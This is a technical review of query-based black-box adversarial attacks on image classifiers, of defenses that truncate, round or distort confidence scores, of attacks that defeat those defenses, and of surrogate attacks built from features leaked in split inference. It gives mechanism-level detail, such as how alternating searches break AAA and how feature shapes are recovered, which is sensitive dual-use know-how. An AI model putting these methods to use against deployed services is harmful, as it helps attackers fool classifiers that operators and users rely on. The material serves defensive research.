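NES throws away its estimate after every step and pays for a new one, while Bandits spends two queries correcting the old one. Ilyas and colleagues compared the two in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 images and allowing at most 10,000 queries for each. These are the results for an L∞ budget:

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Average queries on images that NES also fooled |
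|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, without tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Average query counts can mislead when they cover only successful attacks, as the second row shows. Bandits without tiles needed clearly fewer queries than NES on the images where both attacks succeeded. Its overall average is slightly higher only because it also succeeded on many harder images where NES failed.

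Attacks under an L∞ budget waste part of a gradient estimate, because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each entry. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, searched for the signs directly. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with a list s of plus and minus signs and queries the target at x + εs, using the whole budget on every pixel. It then flips all the signs, the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on, undoing any flip that lowers the score. Suppose an image has four entries and the gradient is (3, 1, −2, −1):

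| Query | Signs tried | Change in S, as a multiple of ε | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | 1 | Starting point |
| 2 | − − − − | −1 | Undo |
| 3 | − − + + | −7 | Undo |
| 4 | + + − − | 7 | Keep |

SignHunter finds all four signs in four queries, where ZOO's two-sided measurements would take eight. This is a favorable case because the entries that share a sign are next to each other. If the signs alternated, SignHunter would have to test entries individually.

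Even if the target returned the exact number of correct signs for each guess, an attacker using any method would need at least n / log₂(n + 1) queries to identify all n signs, or about 14,900 for Inception-v3. SignHunter usually needs far fewer because most of the signs don't have to be right. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's experiments, the correct signs for the 30% of entries with the largest gradients were enough for the fast gradient sign method to cause errors on about 70% of images. Every SignHunter query is also a candidate adversarial example because it uses the full perturbation budget, whereas NES uses most of its queries for tiny changes that only measure a slope.

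In the original tests, SignHunter fooled a classifier of handwritten digits on all 1,000 images with an average of 12 queries, although the perturbation budget of 0.3 was large. Across digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and across both norms, it failed 3.8 times less often than the best earlier attacks, including NES and Bandits, and used 2.5 times fewer queries. Bandits did better on ImageNet under an L2 budget, except at success rates below about 35%. SignHunter is at a disadvantage under an L2 budget because it changes every pixel by the same amount. On a digit image with 784 pixels, an L2 budget of 3 allows it to change each pixel by only about 0.1, while NES can make larger changes to the pixels that matter most.

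SignHunter also did well against models hardened by training on adversarial examples. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked the network from a public CIFAR-10 challenge set by Mądry's group, with at most 5,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Best transfer attack submitted | 63.39% |
| SignHunter, using scores | 47.16% |
| Projected gradient descent, full access | 45.71% |

Using confidence scores closed nearly all of the gap between transfer attacks and attacks with full access to the model, and a successful attack took 569 queries on average. The result was similar for an ImageNet model trained specifically to resist transfer attacks. Earlier transfer attacks had raised its error rate to at most 33.4%, while SignHunter raised it to 40.6% with 20 queries and 90.8% with 1,000.

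### Searching without a gradient

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes score-based attacks as a loop. The attacker generates a new candidate within the budget, computes its margin from the scores, and keeps it only if the margin is the lowest so far. The loop ends when the margin falls below zero or the queries run out. SimBA and Square Attack follow this pattern closely and differ mainly in how they generate candidates.

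*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which picks a direction q at random from a fixed set and tries x + αq, where α is the step size. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries x − αq, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it moves on to another direction. Each step takes at most two queries, and the attacker doesn't need to combine measurements.

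The directions in the set all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and SimBA uses each one only once, so no step can undo an earlier one. This also limits the size of the perturbation. By Pythagoras's theorem, after T steps

‖δ‖₂² ≤ Tα²

With steps of 0.2, for example, the perturbation can't be longer than about 6.3 after 1,000 steps. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the same bound and still describes SimBA as a strong baseline.

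The original SimBA experiments used two sets of directions. In one, each direction changed a single entry of the image. In the other, the directions came from the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Earlier research had found that random noise made of broad, low-frequency waves was more likely to cause errors. An arbitrary set of directions would be impractical for large images, because a complete set for a 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 directions with 150,528 entries each, or about 23 billion numbers.

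Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced Square Attack in 2020. It picks a square at a random position in the image and changes every pixel inside it by the full budget, choosing plus or minus ε separately for each color channel. It keeps the change if the score improves. A 20-by-20-pixel square changes 1,200 entries with one query, while SimBA's pixel version changes one.

Square Attack computes no gradient, but its design is consistent with two properties of gradients that other methods use. If the score is close to linear, the best perturbation under an L∞ budget changes every pixel by the maximum amount, which SignHunter also relies on. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, which is why Bandits can use tiles. Changing a block of pixels in the same direction is therefore more likely to help than changing the same number of scattered pixels in random directions.

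### Query counts in 2026

The original tests of these attacks used different models, budgets and goals, so their query counts aren't directly comparable. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran five attacks under the same conditions before testing their own defense. The attacks were untargeted, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, a limit of 10,000 queries and 1,000 images from each dataset. One of the five, ZO-signSGD, is a relative of NES that measures each direction on one side only. The models here are ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, both undefended, and the averages again cover successful attacks only:

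| Attack | ImageNet success | ImageNet queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 1,615 | 94.6% | 371 |
| NES | 99.3% | 1,406 | 99.5% | 347 |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 428 | 100% | 213 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 314 | 100% | 213 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 74 | 100% | 115 |

Square Attack averaged 74 queries on ImageNet, about one four-thousandth of the number needed to estimate a single coordinate-wise gradient for a 224-by-224 image. The attacks ranked in much the same order on the other two CIFAR-10 networks that Dashtbani and colleagues tested, although on one of them Square Attack was only slightly ahead of SignHunter, with 261 queries to 274.

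NES needed four times as many queries on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, as its dependence on dimension would suggest. Square Attack needed fewer queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the small changes an L∞ budget allows to each pixel add up to a larger effect when there are more pixels, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. ImageNet's 1,000 classes also include many close alternatives, such as similar breeds of dog, so a small change may be enough to make the model misclassify a photograph.

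Square Attack's lead depends on working with pixels. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran six score-based attacks that changed an image generator's compressed representation of a picture instead of its pixels. With at most 360 queries per image, SignHunter reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 22.5%, NES to 24.2%, Square Attack to 37.7% and SimBA to 79.6%. Methods that changed every coordinate in each query did best. With so few queries, SimBA could test only a small fraction of the coordinates.

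### Directions from a surrogate

Bandits and Square Attack rely on general facts about images, whereas a surrogate model lets the attacker guess the gradient for the particular image under attack. An ordinary transfer attack relies on that guess being right. In the NES paper, Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which only 18% of the targeted examples built on surrogates fooled Clarifai's classifier. An attacker who also receives scores can test each guess on the target and discard the bad ones.

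Suya and colleagues call such combinations hybrid attacks. Some start a search from an adversarial example built on the surrogate, and others use the surrogate to decide which directions to try. Still others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate before a transfer attack.

Even a poor surrogate can save many queries. On an image with 150,528 entries, NES needs about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries, before the cosine between its estimate and the true gradient reaches 0.1. A surrogate whose gradient has the same cosine with the target's provides an equally good direction without any queries. The attacker still needs a suitable surrogate and the computing power to calculate its gradients. Training one is easier to justify when they plan to attack many images, because they can reuse it.

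Three attacks use the surrogate's gradients in different ways:

- **P-RGF** (prior-guided random gradient-free) estimates the target's gradient from random directions, as NES does, but tilts them toward the surrogate's gradient. Each direction is u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r, where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1 and r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to it. At λ = 0 the attack ignores the surrogate, and at λ = 1 it tests only the surrogate's gradient. The attack estimates how well the two models' gradients agree and sets λ accordingly.
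- **SimBA-ODS** keeps SimBA's rule for accepting changes but replaces its fixed set of directions. It gives each of the surrogate's logits a random weight, adds them up, and computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the image. Moving in that direction has a strong effect on the surrogate's outputs, and each new set of weights gives a different direction.
- **GFCS** (gradient first, coimage second) begins with the most promising guess, the gradient of the surrogate's margin loss at the current image. If a step in that direction doesn't improve the target's score, it falls back on random directions of the SimBA-ODS kind until one of them works.

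All three methods still depend on the target's scores. If the target returned only labels, an attacker could compute the same directions but couldn't tell which ones lowered the margin. The three methods also use a resource that NES and Square Attack don't use, so a lower query count doesn't by itself make them better search methods.

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022), which introduced GFCS, reports that surrogates are enough for extremely effective score-based attacks on other image networks trained for the same task. It also examines whether the attacker has to use the surrogate again for each new image. In a variant called SimBA-PCA, the attacker collects a surrogate's gradients for many images, extracts the patterns that account for most of their variation, and uses those patterns as SimBA's fixed set of directions.

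These directions worked much better than single pixels. They also beat patterns extracted in the same way from the images themselves, so the surrogate's gradients contained information about the classifiers' weaknesses that the images alone did not. However, the waves of the discrete cosine transform, which require no surrogate, did at least as well when the attacker chose a suitable number of frequencies. The paper concludes that these waves are probably close to the best that any fixed set of directions can do. If so, a surrogate is useful mainly because it can provide a new direction for each image and each step, as it does in GFCS.

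## What happens when scores are cut short, rounded or disguised?

Most of the attacks in the previous section assume that the target model returns an accurate score for every class. The operator can change this without retraining the model by returning scores for fewer classes, returning fewer digits, or altering the scores without changing the label. These changes make score-based attacks harder, but their protection is limited because an attacker who still receives the correct label can switch to a label-only attack.

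### When the target class is missing

In the ZOO experiment that made a classifier label a bagel as a grand piano, "grand piano" started with a probability of 0.0006%. If the classifier had returned only its five most likely classes, "grand piano" would almost certainly not have been among them. The attacker could still have lowered the score for "bagel", but would have had no score to guide the image toward "grand piano".

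Ilyas and colleagues got around this by working in the opposite direction. Their attack starts from a photograph of a grand piano, which the model already recognizes, and gradually turns it into the bagel without letting "grand piano" drop out of the reply:

1. Take an image of the target class and clip it so that no pixel differs from the original image by more than some generous limit.
2. Use NES to estimate the gradient of the target class's probability, and take a step that raises it.
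3. If the target class drops out of the reply, try a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, loosen the limit slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise tighten the limit and repeat, until it reaches the perturbation budget and the target class comes out on top.

The target class's probability works like a reserve, which step 2 builds up and step 4 spends. Ilyas and colleagues compared three kinds of reply in targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with an L∞ budget of 0.05:

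| Reply | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Cutting the reply to a single score roughly quadrupled the number of queries. Removing that score too, leaving only the label, multiplied the number by another 54, although the label-only figure comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues also used their method for the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which had several thousand classes and returned at most ten scores per query, and those scores didn't add up to 1.

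A later experiment by Suya and colleagues makes the single score look much less valuable. They adapted Square Attack and ran targeted attacks using only the top class's confidence, with up to 100,000 queries. Their version clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew. However, SignFlip, which also keeps the image in the target class throughout but uses only the label, beat both over most of the query range.

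This result reflects the methods available, because label-only attacks had improved a great deal since 2018, while hardly anyone had worked on top-k attacks. An attacker who receives a label and a score can always ignore the score and run SignFlip, so the best possible top-1 attack must do at least as well as the label-only attack. Nobody knows how much better it could do. Suya and colleagues note that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks that used every score almost always succeeded. Their first attempts to add the confidence score to label-only attacks suggested that this isn't straightforward.

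### Rounding

A service can also return every score but with fewer digits. The cat photograph from the first section has a probability of 0.6590 for "cat". Suppose a query makes a tiny change to the image that lowers the cat's logit by 0.001 and leaves the other logits alone. The probability falls to 0.6588, and whether the attacker notices depends on the number of decimal places:

| Decimal places | Reply before | Reply after | Fall in the logit needed to change the reply |
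|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6590 | 0.6588 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.040 |

When scores are rounded to three decimal places, the attacker can measure a slope of zero even though a change to the input helped. Rounding can also exaggerate a change. If the probability falls from 0.6586 to 0.6584, the reported score falls from 0.659 to 0.658, which is five times the true difference.

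Rounding hides much larger changes when the model is confident. At a probability of 0.999, rounding to three decimal places hides any fall in the logit smaller than about 0.4, which is roughly 180 times the threshold for the cat. An attack on a confident model may therefore have trouble getting started, then speed up as the probability falls.

These figures come from the softmax formula, not from tests of attacks, but they suggest which attacks coarse scores would weaken most. ZOO and NES compare images that are almost identical, so their signal is the first to disappear. They can compare images that are further apart, but this makes the slope estimate less accurate if the score curves. Square Attack and SignHunter use the whole perturbation budget in each query, so the changes they cause are more likely to show up in coarse scores.

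### False margins

Some operators prefer to return detailed scores that mislead an attacker. One way is to add random noise to each image before classifying it, but this makes the model less accurate. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, the noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.1 to 4 percentage points. An operator can avoid most of this loss in accuracy by altering the scores after the model has chosen its label.

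*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first defense of this type, AAA. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals, typically 6 logits long, and reverses the slope inside each one. If the true margin is L and the midpoint of its interval is c, the linear version's target for the reported margin is 2c − L.

For example, a true margin of 5 lies between 0 and 6, so AAA reflects it about the midpoint, 3, and reports 1. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 2, the reported margin rises to 4 and the attacker discards the change. As the true margin shrinks, the reported one falls only when the true one crosses into the next interval, such as from 6.1 (reported as 11.9) to 5.9 (reported as 0.1), and then starts rising again. A second version replaces these jumps with a sine wave around the true margin, so the reported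 margin moves the wrong way in only part of each interval.

Customers may still need the confidence scores to be well calibrated, so that, for example, the model is correct on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. AAA therefore looks for logits that produce the false margin and also keep the top probability close to a calibrated value. It can do both to some extent because the margin depends on two classes and the top probability depends on all of them. Dashtbani and colleagues found that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the sine version of AAA lowered the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 2.7% to 2.2%.

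In the original tests, a CIFAR-10 network protected by AAA kept 80.59% accuracy against Square Attack, with 2,500 queries per image and an L∞ budget of 8/255. A network trained on adversarial examples, the best earlier defense, kept 67.44%. That comparison covers only score-based attacks. Adversarial training changes the network itself, so it also helps against full-access and transfer attacks, which AAA does not defend against.

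An attacker who knows that the operator uses linear AAA can search for changes that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues designed sine AAA to prevent this, but in 2026 two groups published the same way around it. The attacker lowers the reported margin until the search gets stuck, then raises it until the search gets stuck again, and keeps alternating. Dashtbani and colleagues called this the Pendulum attack. It increased Square Attack's success rate against sine AAA on CIFAR-10 from 45.80% to 81.42%, but also increased the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

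The other group, Fu and colleagues, argued that any smooth stretch of a curve can mislead an attacker who is lowering the margin or one who is raising it, but not both. Their Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, therefore cuts each interval into narrow strips and switches between two lines from one strip to the next. In the interval from 0 to 6, with their settings, the upper line reports 1.8 + 0.7L and the lower line reports 1.8 − 0.3L:

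| True margin | Reported on the upper line | Reported on the lower line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

An attacker who accepts an image with a reported margin of 0.3 then gets stuck, because every better image in the same interval has a higher reported margin. If they try to raise the margin instead, they get stuck on the upper line.

Fu and colleagues tested the defense on three ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images that each model had classified correctly. They ran Square Attack with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, in its standard form and with three changes. One alternated directions, one accepted a worse image half the time, and one used simulated annealing, which accepts worse images less and less often. These are the percentages of images that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly:

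| Attack | No defense | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 52.4 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Alternating | 5.9 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Half the time | 36.4 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Annealing | 58.1 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

The alternating attack broke both versions of AAA but barely affected Dashed Line Defense. Fu and colleagues treat Dashed Line Defense's 60.9% accuracy under the annealing attack as its worst case. But annealing is a weak attack even on the undefended model, where it left 58.1% of images correctly classified, compared with 1.6% for the standard attack. The 60.9% therefore shows only that four particular attacks failed, and a better one might reduce accuracy much further.

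They also proved a limit on the standard attack for a simplified version that picks one of the two lines at random. If p is the chance of the upper line, e is the most that one change can move the margin, and the true margin starts at τ or more, where τ is the length of an interval, then the attack succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the limit is about 0.05% if each change moves the margin by at most 0.5 logits, but 50% if a change can move it by 3. Square Attack makes large changes, which may help explain why it still succeeded on 28% of the images.

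Fu and colleagues advise against using the random version in practice. An attacker can submit the same image until two different margins come back. The larger one lies on the upper line, which slopes the right way. Fu and colleagues estimate that this takes five queries per image on average, but with two equally likely replies it takes only three. The fixed version always gives the same reply to the same image, but its strips are only 0.12 logits wide, so an attacker might get margins from both lines by adding a little noise to the image. None of the four attacks used this method.

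They didn't measure calibration either. Their defense never shifts the margin by more than 6 logits, but a shift within that limit can still change the confidence a lot. If only two classes are plausible, reporting a margin of 5 as 0.3 could lower the confidence from 99% to 57%.

### Random scaling and computed distortions

Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026, multiplies all logits by a random number m, drawn anew for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the confidence varies widely. For the cat photograph, m = 0.5 gives a probability of 0.502, m = 1 gives the true 0.659, and m = 3 gives 0.950. When a query gets a small m, the attacker sees a low margin and accepts the change, whether or not it helped. Later improvements then look worse unless they also get a small m.

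With m between 0.5 and 1,000, these were the success rates against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, under the same conditions as the comparison of undefended models in the previous section:

| Attack | No defense | Random Logit Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 21.4% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 48.5% |

The defense increased the expected calibration error of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 2.7% to 4.5%. The classifier's error rate was 4.47%, which would also be its calibration error if it always reported 100% confidence. About 99% of the random multipliers in this range are larger than 10, so nearly every reply reports a confidence close to 100%, and customers receive little more than a label. A narrower range, from 0.5 to 10, gave an average calibration error of 4.0%.

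Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who submits each image several times and averages the replies. On CIFAR-10, ten repeats raised Square Attack's success rate from 36% to 43% for the wide range of multipliers, and from 40% to 55% for the narrow one. With 25 to 100 repeats, it rose to 62–76%, depending on the settings.

Averaging may not be necessary. The same multiplier, m, applies to every logit, so it cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. The cat's logit exceeds the dog's by 1.0 and the car's by 1.9, a ratio of 0.526. With m = 3, the differences become 3.0 and 5.7, and the ratio is still 0.526. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the true margin does, so an attacker could minimize it and ignore m. This requires sufficiently precise scores for at least three classes, but Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns the scaled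 logits themselves. Their tests of an informed attacker covered only averaging.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, describes a defense that uses the gradient the attacker is trying to estimate, which the operator can compute from the model's weights. For each query, the defense looks for altered probabilities that keep the label the same but whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one. Because the changes aren't random, the attacker can't average them away.

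An attacker who takes a small step in a random direction will misjudge whether it helped with a probability equal to the angle between the true and reported gradients divided by 180 degrees. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed at around 25 to 28 degrees during Square Attack, compared with about 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. At 27 degrees, the attacker would misjudge 15% of such steps. Since the angle is well below 90 degrees, following the reported gradient would still lower the true margin, so the angle alone doesn't explain why the defense works as well as it does.

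With up to 1,000 queries per image, the success rates against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget were:

| Attack | No defense | AAA, sine | Random Logit Scaling (0.5 to 10) | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 43.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 32.1% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 38.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

Successful runs of Square Attack against gradient confusion took only 11 queries on average, so the attack mostly either succeeded almost at once or failed. Gradient confusion's advantage over AAA didn't fully carry over to ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier with a different architecture, where Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA.

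The paper then reports results for averaging and the Pendulum attack against gradient confusion on ViT-B/16. It gives the higher of the two success rates, 30.1%, as the worst case. The ordinary attack succeeded 33.8% of the time, so neither change helped the attacker. This isn't surprising, because averaging counters randomness and the Pendulum attack counters AAA's waves. An attack designed for gradient confusion would be a more informative test.

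Gradient confusion also distorts the scores more than Random Logit Scaling or AAA does. On ImageNet, its changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 and 0.28, which means it moved 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The total exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defense adjusts the probabilities again after the optimization. The paper reports that the defense adds about 15% to computing time. It doesn't report calibration error.

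### Query histories and compression

The known ways around these defenses usually take more queries, which an operator can watch for. A score-based attack sends a long series of nearly identical images, so a service that stores earlier queries can look for such a series and block the account. Fu and colleagues point out that this forces attackers to use fewer queries. Query-history detection could therefore complement altered scores, since averaging submits the same image repeatedly and the Pendulum attack needed about 25 times as many queries as the ordinary one. However, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, cite a method called OARS that lets attacks evade this kind of detection. They note that a firewall may still flag a sudden spike in traffic.

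An attack that needs few queries may leave detectable traces in the finished image. Panebianco and colleagues trained a detector on the frequency patterns of original and altered images, using 150 examples per attack. Given one original image and one altered by Square Attack, the detector would rank the altered one as more suspicious 96% of the time. For SimBA's pixel version, which took more queries, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

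Ordinary image compression can also undo an attack, even if nobody intends it as a defense. JPEG, the most common format for photographs online, saves space by discarding fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation. Panebianco and colleagues altered pictures of cats until a classifier labeled them as dogs, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, and then compressed them. They counted an example as surviving if the confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05:

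| Attack | Median fall in confidence | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA, pixels | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| SimBA, waves | 0.50 | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | 0.50 | 15.3% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 18.7% |

ECLIPSE blurs its gradient estimates so that neighboring pixels change together. Its developers attribute its results, and to a lesser extent Square Attack's, to these coarser patterns, which compression is less likely to remove.

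The low survival rates may partly reflect when the attacks stopped. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so even a small drop in confidence afterward can make the attack fail. An attacker who expected compression could continue until the confidence was much higher. The experiment also applied compression only after the attack had finished. If a service compresses every upload before classifying it, the scores already include the effect of compression, and the attacker's search will favor changes that survive it.

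## What can an attacker learn from features leaving the target model?

An operator who disguises a model's scores may still expose its intermediate features through split inference, which divides a network between a device and a cloud server:

f(x) = f_c(f_e(x))

Here f_e is the part of the model on the device (the "edge"), f_c is the part in the cloud, and h = f_e(x) is the feature representation that the device sends to the cloud. This split spares a weak device most of the computation and keeps the image itself on the device. Sending the features is still a separate privacy risk, because Ren, He and colleagues (2025) reconstructed private images from such features in *What Your Features Reveal*.

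Attackers can exploit a model split between a device and a server in different ways. In *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has the device's layers, including their weights, and computes universal perturbations from those layers alone. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026), the attacker leaves the image unchanged and blends the features on their way to the server with features typical of another class. The gray-box attacker only submits images and reads the features that come out, then uses them to build a better surrogate.

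### Recovering the shape of the features

Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) developed this attack in *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or the layer at which it is split, and intercepts the features as one long list of numbers. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, those numbers originally formed a block of C channels, each a grid of H rows and W columns. The device flattened the block before sending it, so the attacker can see the list's length, d = C × H × W, but not C, H or W individually.

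The order of the list gives the shape away. Neighboring positions in a feature grid tend to rise and fall together, and after flattening, the position directly below a given one comes W places later. The attacker can find this repetition as follows:

1. Collect the features of N images and compute their covariance matrix Σ, which has d rows and d columns and records how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Blocks of W by W entries appear along its diagonal.
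2. Average each row of Σ to get a list μ₁, μ₂, …, and compare the list with a copy of itself shifted by k places: R(k) = Σᵢ μᵢ · μᵢ₊ₖ. The highest peak away from k = 0 gives W.
3. Multiply W by the input image's ratio of height to width to get H, since convolutional layers usually preserve that ratio.
4. Divide d by H × W to get C.

For example, if square images produce lists of 16,384 numbers and the peak is at 8, the features form 256 channels of 8 by 8. Computing the covariance matrix from 512 images takes about 137 billion multiplications, a small job for a graphics processor. Using 512 images, Rossolini and colleagues recovered the correct width for every network and split point they tried, but the peaks were harder to read when they used only a few images.

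An operator could break up the blocks by shuffling the entries before sending them. But if the shuffle were always the same, the correlations between entries would remain, and an attacker could try to use them to restore the original order.

### Training the surrogate on features

The attacker now needs a surrogate with a layer that produces features of the same shape as the target's. Rossolini and colleagues cut a standard network in two and inserted adapter layers at the cut. One adapter converts the surrogate's features to the target's shape. It changes the number of channels with a 1-by-1 convolution, which computes each new channel as a weighted sum of the old ones at the same position, and then resizes the grid. Another adapter converts the result back to the shape that the rest of the surrogate takes as input.

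The surrogate's first part, g_e, ends with the converted features. Training then lowers a combined loss over the attacker's images:

L = α · L_features + β · L_out

L_features is the squared distance between the two sets of features, ‖f_e(x) − g_e(x)‖². L_out depends on what else the attacker sees. If the target returns scores, L_out measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the target's. If the target returns only a label, the surrogate learns to predict that label. If it returns neither, the surrogate learns from the correct labels of the attacker's own images.

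The chain rule suggests why matching features should help. The gradient that the attacker wants is

∇ₓL = J_eᵀ · ∇ₕL

where J_e is the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel, and ∇ₕL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. A surrogate trained only on outputs can reach the right answers through entirely different features, and its gradient may then point somewhere else. Matching the features as well pushes it to imitate both halves of the computation separately. It also supplies far more information per query. In the example above, each image yields 16,384 numbers to match, compared with ten scores from a ten-class classifier.

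### How much the features add

Rossolini and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10. They trained the surrogate, a VGG16 network, from scratch on 5,000 images from the dataset's test set and attacked the other 5,000. The targets were another VGG16, a ResNet56 and a MobileNetV2, all already trained on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, they split both target and surrogate after the second block of layers and weighted the two parts of the loss equally.

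Their headline result is for projected gradient descent on the surrogate, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and no queries to the target during the attack itself. The adversarial examples fooled the target 96% of the time when the surrogate had learned from features, and 61% when it hadn't. The results for each target, in percent, show how much depends on the outputs. Those with features add a rounded gain to a rounded baseline, so they may be off by a point:

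| Surrogate trained on | VGG16 | ResNet56 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 42 | 45 | 49 |
| Target's scores | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Features and correct labels | 86 | 81 | 87 |
| Features and target's scores | 96 | 95 | 97 |

An attacker who sees the features but no output does much better than one who sees every score but no features. Hiding the scores therefore achieves little if attackers can still read the features.

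The surrogate trained on features also helps attackers who can query the target during the attack. GFCS tries the surrogate's gradient first and checks each step against the target's scores. With an L2 budget of 1.0 and at most 100 queries per image, the surrogate raised GFCS's success rate against ResNet56 from 69.6% to 96.7% and cut the average number of queries per successful attack from 25 to 11. With no L2 budget and at most 25 queries, it cut the perturbation's average L2 length from 0.78 to 0.42.

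GFCS did almost as well, at 95.7%, with a surrogate trained without the target's outputs. But GFCS needs the target's scores to run, so this attacker had access to them and just didn't use them in training. The test with no queries is better evidence about attacks when outputs are hidden. The GFCS success rates are all consistent with samples of only 92 or 93 images per target, which is enough to establish a gain of 27 points but not to rank results a few points apart.

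### Where the network is split

The attacker doesn't know how deep in the network the features come from, and a wrong guess can be costly. Rossolini and colleagues tried every combination of three split points. These are the success rates against ResNet56 for projected gradient descent at 8/255, compared with 62% for a surrogate trained without features:

| Target split after | Surrogate split after block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
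|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 70% | 61% | 47% |
| Block 2 | 79% | 91% | 86% |
| Block 3 | 17% | 44% | 84% |

The surrogate did worst when it had to reproduce deep features with only its first few layers, classifying just 18% of ordinary images correctly.

That failure is easy to notice, so Rossolini and colleagues have the attacker train a surrogate for each possible split and keep the one that is most accurate on ordinary images. All the surrogates use the same intercepted features, so this takes no further queries. Across the three targets and three split points, this rule picks the best surrogate in seven of nine cases. In the other two, where the target is split after the first block, two surrogates are almost equally accurate and the rule picks the one that is worse for the attack. The attack then succeeds 61% and 63% of the time, about the same as with no features.

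The operator's choice of split matters too. In a second experiment, on photographs of house numbers, later splits mostly gave the attacker more:

| Target | No features | Features after block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74% | 73% | 85% | 88% |

Early features stay close to the pixel values, which the attacker already knows, so they reveal less about how the network reaches its decision. Features from MobileNetV2's first block didn't help the attacker at all. But being close to the pixels also makes the user's image easier to reconstruct from these features, so an early split isn't a good general defense.

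### How far the result extends

These experiments used 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, so we can't tell from them whether 5,000 images would be enough to copy the features of a large ImageNet classifier. The attacker's images also came from the same dataset as the test images. An attacker who had a different kind of photograph would match the target's features on inputs unlike those they want to attack, and might gain less.

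The comparison may also overstate how much the features help an attacker. A surrogate trained from scratch on 5,000 images is a weak baseline, and many attackers could start from a public network that already recognizes similar objects. Rossolini and colleagues left pretrained surrogates to later work and warned that distilling features into them may be harder.

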